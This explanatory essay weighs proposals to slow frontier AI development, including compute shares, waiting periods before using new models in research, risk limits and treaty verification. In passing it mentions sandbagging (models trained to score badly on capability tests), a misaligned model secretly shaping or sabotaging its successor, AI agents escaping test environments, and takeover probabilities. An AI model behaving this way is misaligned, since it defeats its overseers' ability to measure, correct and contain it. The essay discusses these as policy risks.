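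A company could get around the inference share by having a customer generate training data and then buying the data back, or by training on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would prohibit both. A company could get around the safety share by presenting ordinary research as safety research. Auditors would find the two hard to tell apart, so the proposal relies on requiring companies to publish the results. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost, and its competitors would get the results too.

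Requiring researchers to publish all their code could also make the results of safety experiments less relevant to companies' real models, because companies might keep their best methods out of those experiments. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some secrets to stay out of the published code and would start with a safety share of about 5%.

A percentage also doesn't limit the absolute amount of research. Suppose a company used half its compute for improving models before the law and 5% afterwards. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, the 5% will equal the original half after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the shares accordingly. Companies could train their models to do badly on those tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. A law would also need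 to specify the period over which it measures the shares, since a company allowed 5% of a year's compute could use every chip for research for 18 days.

### Nine-month-old models

Companies increasingly use AI models to develop better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's third option would let them use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier, though that figure is provisional. An auditor would check when the model's training ended and whether its work counted as AI research.

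Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much the length matters. Suppose building a new model takes six months with today's tools, and each new model doubles the speed of research as soon as researchers are allowed to use it.

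| Rule | First new model | Fifth new model | Time between the fourth and the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 months | 11.6 months | 11 days |
| 14-day wait | 6 months | 12.5 months | 18 days |
| 90-day wait | 6 months | 16.5 months | 46 days |
| Nine-month wait | 6 months | 21.8 months | 68 days |
| Compute shares that halve the speed of research | 12 months | 23.3 months | 23 days |

Waiting periods don't delay the first model, but the longer ones slow later models considerably. Compute shares delay every model in proportion, so most of the extra time comes early. The AI Futures Project's own modelling shows the same pattern. A waiting period also has little effect if AI doesn't speed up research much, so people who doubt there will be a large speedup have less reason to oppose the rule.

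The group sees two further advantages. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them in their own research, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could secretly shape its successor.

The law would have to define AI research. A programmer might, for example, use a new model to fix ordinary software that researchers also use. An exception for safety research would preserve useful work, but companies could mislabel other research as safety work. The AI Futures Project would drop the exception if it proved too easy to abuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work. The law would also have to define when training ends. Otherwise a company could declare a model finished to start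 the nine months, then keep improving it with small updates.

### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk itself, if a government could carry it out well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the probability that a company's work would lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a maximum, for example 1% a month.

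That maximum still allows a large total risk, because the risk builds up across companies and months. With three companies at 1% a month, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 30% after one year and 40% after 17 months. With ten companies it is 70% after one year, so the limit for each company would have to fall as more companies joined. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1% is enormously high by the standards of aviation. Its case for the figure depends on its estimates that, in its example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover and that the United States could reduce this only to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

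A risk limit slows only work that the assessors consider dangerous. A company could lower its estimated risk by using a safer design that needed ten times as much compute, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. Compute shares wouldn't reward either decision. But a company could also lower the estimate just by persuading the assessors, whose figures nobody can check against past catastrophes. And because the assessment covers only the near future, it gives companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years.

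### Which option is best?

The AI Futures Project suggests moving from the simplest option to the most demanding, and choosing either compute shares or the age rule. It considers a good risk limit better than constant shares because slowing down matters most once AI is very capable, when the danger is greater and the models can help more with safety research.

Auditors can check compute shares. The shares also apply equally to every company, which makes them hard to use against a company the government dislikes. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could later compare the records with the required percentages. If an official pressured a risk assessor to change an estimate, it would be very hard to prove that the estimate wasn't an honest judgment.

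The choice therefore depends on how much one trusts the institutions. Until a country has experienced assessors, compute shares or an age rule seem safer, because officials can at least tell whether a company has complied. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with trials, especially of a safety share between 5% and 20%. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits would be useful today, but all support them once AI can fully automate programming, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

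### The pacing statements of 2026

The best-known calls for a slowdown in 2026 are much less specific than these proposals. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter did not propose a particular limit.

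In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on safety can keep up. He had three steps in mind:

- independent evaluators with lasting, employee-like access to each leading company
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as it is possible and verifiable.

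Anthropic committed itself to the first step. The second would need government help, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. None of the steps includes a number, and Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objected that the EU already requires much of what Amodei describes, such as testing and incident reports. That is true of the safety measures, but the AI Act's duties don't limit how fast a company may progress.

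*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day wait, which a regulator could extend. According to InfoCom, the pacing principle would let authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, and a law would still have to define those limits and choose who measures them.

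OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Applying such a limit would require a way to measure intelligence beyond the human level. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports.

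### Would China win?

The most common objection is that a country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei himself rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Supporters of limits reply that the United States has some time to spare. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if they stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. Slower American progress would therefore also slow China somewhat. American companies could use the time to protect their models against theft, and speed up again if China came too close. Scher and colleagues, however, expect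 an American pause to gain only around six months.

These estimates support a short domestic limit, but not one that lasts for many years. A longer limit needs China's participation, which is why MIRI drafted a treaty. Amodei would instead preserve the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such a ban may make an agreement harder to reach. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The draft treaty also restricts exports, but only to countries that stay outside it, so China could keep its access to chips by joining.

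Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The question is useful because someone who would still oppose such a pause has an objection that no treaty with China can resolve.

### Chips that pile up

Factories can keep making chips while training is limited. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a four-year halt, a training run that would have taken 160 days at the start could take ten days at the end. The AI Futures Project compares this unused compute to dry tinder, because AI might advance extremely fast if an agreement collapsed. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban may also buy chips in advance and hide them.

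The draft treaty includes possible limits on yearly chip production, which would allow countries to replace old chips and expand modestly. It does not require them to destroy the chips they have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying them would be safer, since a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild its industry. But destroying them would also prevent people from using existing AI systems.

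The problem is smaller for a domestic limit that lasts about a year, because less compute can accumulate. Compute shares don't remove the problem, because a company could switch many of the chips that serve customers under a 70% rule to training on the day the rule ended.

### The benefits people would lose

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, any delay will result in some deaths.

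Defenders of limits point out that existing models would remain available, and that the draft treaty has an exception for medical technology. This is a good answer if a specialised model is enough to find a cure, but a weaker one if the cure requires a more capable general-purpose model, since that model might also help someone make a biological weapon.

One can compare a delay with the risk it removes. If AI would bring equal benefits every year for T years, and a delay of t years lowers the chance of losing them all by p, the delay is worthwhile when:

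p × T > t

If the benefits last 100 years, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, and a 30-year halt only if it lowers the risk by more than 30 points. The calculation leaves out the harm of the catastrophe itself, and including it would strengthen the case for delay. It also treats future patients as replacements for people who die waiting, an assumption many would reject.

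How much a slowdown reduces risk also depends on what researchers do with the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues doubt that a few years would be enough and would rather prepare for a long halt that governments can end early.

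## Can the rule be enforced?

To enforce a rule, somebody has to notice a possible violation, collect evidence that a court or a rival government will accept, and impose a penalty large enough to deter violations. Suppose the company with the 800-billion-parameter model reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP under a threshold of 10^26, but leaves out post-training that brings the true total to 1.04 × 10^26. An employee may tell an official about the missing work, but the official can't prove the violation without the company's records. If the fine is smaller than the cost of complying, the company may risk the fine.

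### Who would notice?

Present laws rely mainly on developers to report their own compute. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States under Executive Order 14110 set up an independent technical way to check those figures. Self-reporting is inexpensive, and before training starts the developer may be the only one who knows how large the run will be. Filing a false report is also risky for the developer, because many engineers know how long a cluster ran.

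But developers can report only what they know. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports on the incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. She said the Commission still lacked an overall picture, though, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Developers can track compute more easily because they pay for every hour of chip time, so these failures cast more doubt on incident reporting than on compute counts.

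To bill customers, companies that rent out chips log the type and number of chips and the hours used, and they usually know the power draw and network traffic too. With these records, a regulator can calculate the most compute a customer could have used. Meta's Llama run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 41% of peak speed, so the same chips could have performed at most about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time and number format. If Meta had rented the chips, a regulator could have used the billing records alone to confirm that the run was below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not that it was below 5 × 10^25.

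A cloud provider can't see chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere. A developer could split a run among several providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit, and no provider would notice unless they shared information. Software can help distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari cites tests in which it was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

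Auditors inside a company can learn much more. The AI Futures Project would give them the same access as a privileged employee, so they could read training logs and ask engineers what a cluster did last month. Such access is probably the only way to settle disputes over which work counts toward the total, such as whether a discarded part of a run contributed to the finished model. But auditors may miss a cluster that the company never mentions. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The highest level, which is not yet feasible, aims to detect active deception through short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample chips.

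Whistleblowers can reveal a hidden cluster or a deliberately false report. The AI Futures Project thinks employee interviews and legal protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties for cheating are harsh. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report serious dangers or violations. A run on thousands of chips is hard to keep secret because it involves many people. Still, a tip usually only starts an investigation, because few employees know the exact amount of compute used.

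Companies that build products on someone else's model can also report suspected violations of the AI Act through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies are more likely to notice missing documentation than a wrong compute figure.

### Mechanisms in and around the chips

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms, some of which need no change to the chips. The ratings are adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to score a technology from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a proven system). "Currently deployable" means levels 7 to 9, "near-term" 4 to 6, "requires R&D" 2 or 3, and "speculative" 1. Ansari rated the most advanced version of each mechanism in the public literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings reflect one researcher's reading, without a formal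 survey of experts, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress in secret.

| Mechanism | What a regulator could learn or do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Find out how many chips a customer used, and for how long | Currently deployable |
| Monitoring of electricity use | Notice that a large cluster is busy, but not what it is doing | Currently deployable, for coarse detection |
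| Physical inspection | Confirm that declared chips are where they should be | Currently deployable |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Find out who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Chip location tracking by software | Find out roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Operation counters built into chips | Measure training compute directly | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Check that a run matches the developer's description | Requires R&D |
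| Off-switches built into chips | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Requires R&D |
| Joint cryptographic approval | Prevent a run unless several governments agree to it | Speculative |

The counter would be the most useful for enforcing a compute threshold, because it would replace an estimate with a measurement. Nvidia's H100 can already count its floating-point operations, but that feature is meant for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can interfere with it. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. With up to 40,000 transistors per block, they would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once a designer adds protection against physical attacks.

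Even a perfect counter would measure only one chip's operations. Someone would still have to add up the counts from thousands of chips, assign them to a particular model and decide which operations the law includes.

Such counters would also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can require such features most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which Ansari expects to remain the case until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Ansari therefore advises legislators to fund the research now and not to pass laws that assume the technology exists.

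The chips would not have to be tamper-proof. A company that only wants to avoid paperwork will give up if cheating costs more than complying. A government can take a chip apart in a laboratory, but it can't do that to thousands of chips, and inspectors could look for traces of the attack. Off-switches raise a more political problem, since few countries would want a foreign government to be able to turn off their data centres.

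### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to correct a violation or reduce a risk, and impose a fine, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can also block a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

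Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may demand a model's parameters, its source code and any access that the company's own employees have. They can make the company switch off logging of their activity so that it can't see which tests they run. In urgent cases, they can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if a violation seems likely at first sight and there is a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It normally has five years from the end of the violation to impose the fine, though each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years.

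These powers let the Commission gather strong evidence about a model it already suspects, but it needs staff to work out which models to suspect. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about two per member of the unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

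By early December 2026, the Commission had officially only requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The requests about safety also covered outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. In November, Virkkunen said that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

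These cases may also test how early the law applies. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that it would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's position is reasonable for incidents, though a court may disagree. A rule that limits training would need a clearer legal basis, because the regulator would have to act while the model was still inside the company.

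The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over certain products, including some that companies build on their own general-purpose models. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these powers include inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a violation continues. For a company with €20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty is about €2.7 million a day.

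### How large a fine has to be

The American state laws have much lower maximum fines. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, the attorney general brings the case.

If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it when

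p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes the violation, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by it. Suppose a company can save $5 million by avoiding an audit. A single fine of $1 million, or even $3 million, would not deter it even if punishment were certain. A fine of $15 million, roughly the AI Act's minimum ceiling, works if the chance of punishment is above one in three. For the firm with $20 billion in revenue, 3% of turnover is $600 million, and a chance of just under 1% is enough.

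Companies also care about their reputation and their government contracts, and one that breaks several duties can owe several fines. Low fines may therefore be adequate for disclosure laws, which require little of a company that already publishes most of the information, but they would be far too low to enforce a cap. A company that expects to earn $2 billion from a forbidden model would still gain by breaking the law, even if it were certain to be fined $600 million.

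A cap therefore needs a penalty that removes the benefit of breaking it, such as a ban on selling the model. Cloud providers can also cut off a customer, which Ansari rates as deployable now, but this doesn't work against a company that owns its chips. Ordering the company to delete the model is less reliable, because copies may remain.

No regulator can fine a government that breaks a treaty. Barnett writes that states must expect other countries to discover violations and respond, in extreme cases with military force. Few governments would take such a step based on a doubtful estimate, so treaties need better evidence than domestic laws do.

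### The treaty that took 16 years

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a precedent for a numerical limit that was hard to verify. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974, agreeing not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. Each country had to estimate the other's yields from a distance, using the seismic waves from the explosions.

These estimates were rough because seismic magnitude rises only with the logarithm of the yield. A typical formula is

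magnitude = a + 0.75 × log(yield)

An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.8. A legal test of 150 kilotons could therefore look like an illegal one of 280. The constant a also depends on the rock at the test site. American scientists knew its value well for Nevada, but the rock under the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better, so using the Nevada value made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

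Both countries said in 1976 that they would respect the limit, although the treaty was not yet in force. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. A new protocol in 1990 gave each the right to take measurements close to the other's larger explosions, and the treaty entered into force that December with the limit still at 150 kilotons.

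A compute cap would have a similar problem. Anyone who knew only how long Meta's chips ran could overestimate the Llama run's compute by a factor of up to 2.4, a larger error than in the seismic example. The two governments resolved their dispute through better access, without changing the limit, and inspectors inside data centres could resolve disputes about compute in the same way. But a secret training run would be harder to detect than a large nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. The run may leave few signs except heat and a large electricity bill.

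The treaty also took 16 years to enter into force. Its limit stayed useful throughout because a kiloton did as much damage in 1990 as in 1974, whereas a FLOP produces more capability every year as algorithms improve.

### When small computers are enough

Barnett builds on this problem in *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026. Barnett assumes a cap on training like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which leaves small groups of chips unmonitored. As algorithms improve, the cap has to fall, and eventually a computer small enough to go unmonitored can exceed it. Governments must then monitor ever smaller computers, and if a single consumer chip can exceed the cap, enforcement becomes practically impossible.

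The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100 chips shows how soon this could happen. Such a group can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year. Suppose, with an invented figure, that training a catastrophically dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, 16 chips could train one within a year after

log(10^26 / (5 × 10^23)) / log g

years. Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold for g, and the middle row uses Epoch AI's best guess.

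| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Until 16 unmonitored chips are enough | Until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 7.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |

Faster chips would shorten these times, as would distributed training, which combines computers in different places over the internet. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

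Barnett's argument assumes that efficiency keeps improving quickly, even for training runs small enough for 16 chips. It also assumes that some model below the cap would be dangerous enough to justify this much monitoring. Barnett defines such models broadly, including any that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor or that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe. Finally, the argument assumes that governments need near certainty, because one missed run could be a disaster and because rivals will accept a long halt only if they can verify it.

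The first assumption is the easiest to question. Nobody has shown that efficiency can keep improving until a few chips are enough, and any given ability may require a minimum amount of compute. The highest efficiency estimates measure how quickly followers catch up with leading models. A cap that stopped new leading models would give followers less to learn from, so progress might slow considerably. Small clusters also have limited memory, and Barnett suggests a maximum amount of memory for unmonitored clusters, which could keep large models off them.

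A research ban like the one in the draft treaty would also slow the process, and Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would probably require one. Governments could interview researchers regularly. Relatively few people can currently advance the most capable models, so a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But watching human researchers will achieve much less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

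The cap could also fall more slowly if society's defences improved. Barnett concedes that governments that accept less certainty, for example by relying on liability or on companies' safety reports, have less need for such close monitoring. A reporting rule can still be useful if it misses a few small developers, but a ban meant to prevent a single catastrophe may fail completely if it misses one.

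Barnett thinks that control over algorithms, once lost, is almost impossible to regain, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. He also doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return in time. He therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now, limit direct sales to small buyers in favour of cloud access, and protect whistleblowers. Small buyers would lose some independence and privacy, but none of these measures would stop anyone from training a model. Several would also help enforce an ordinary reporting threshold, because an official who knows where the large clusters are can check whether their owners have reported what they trained.
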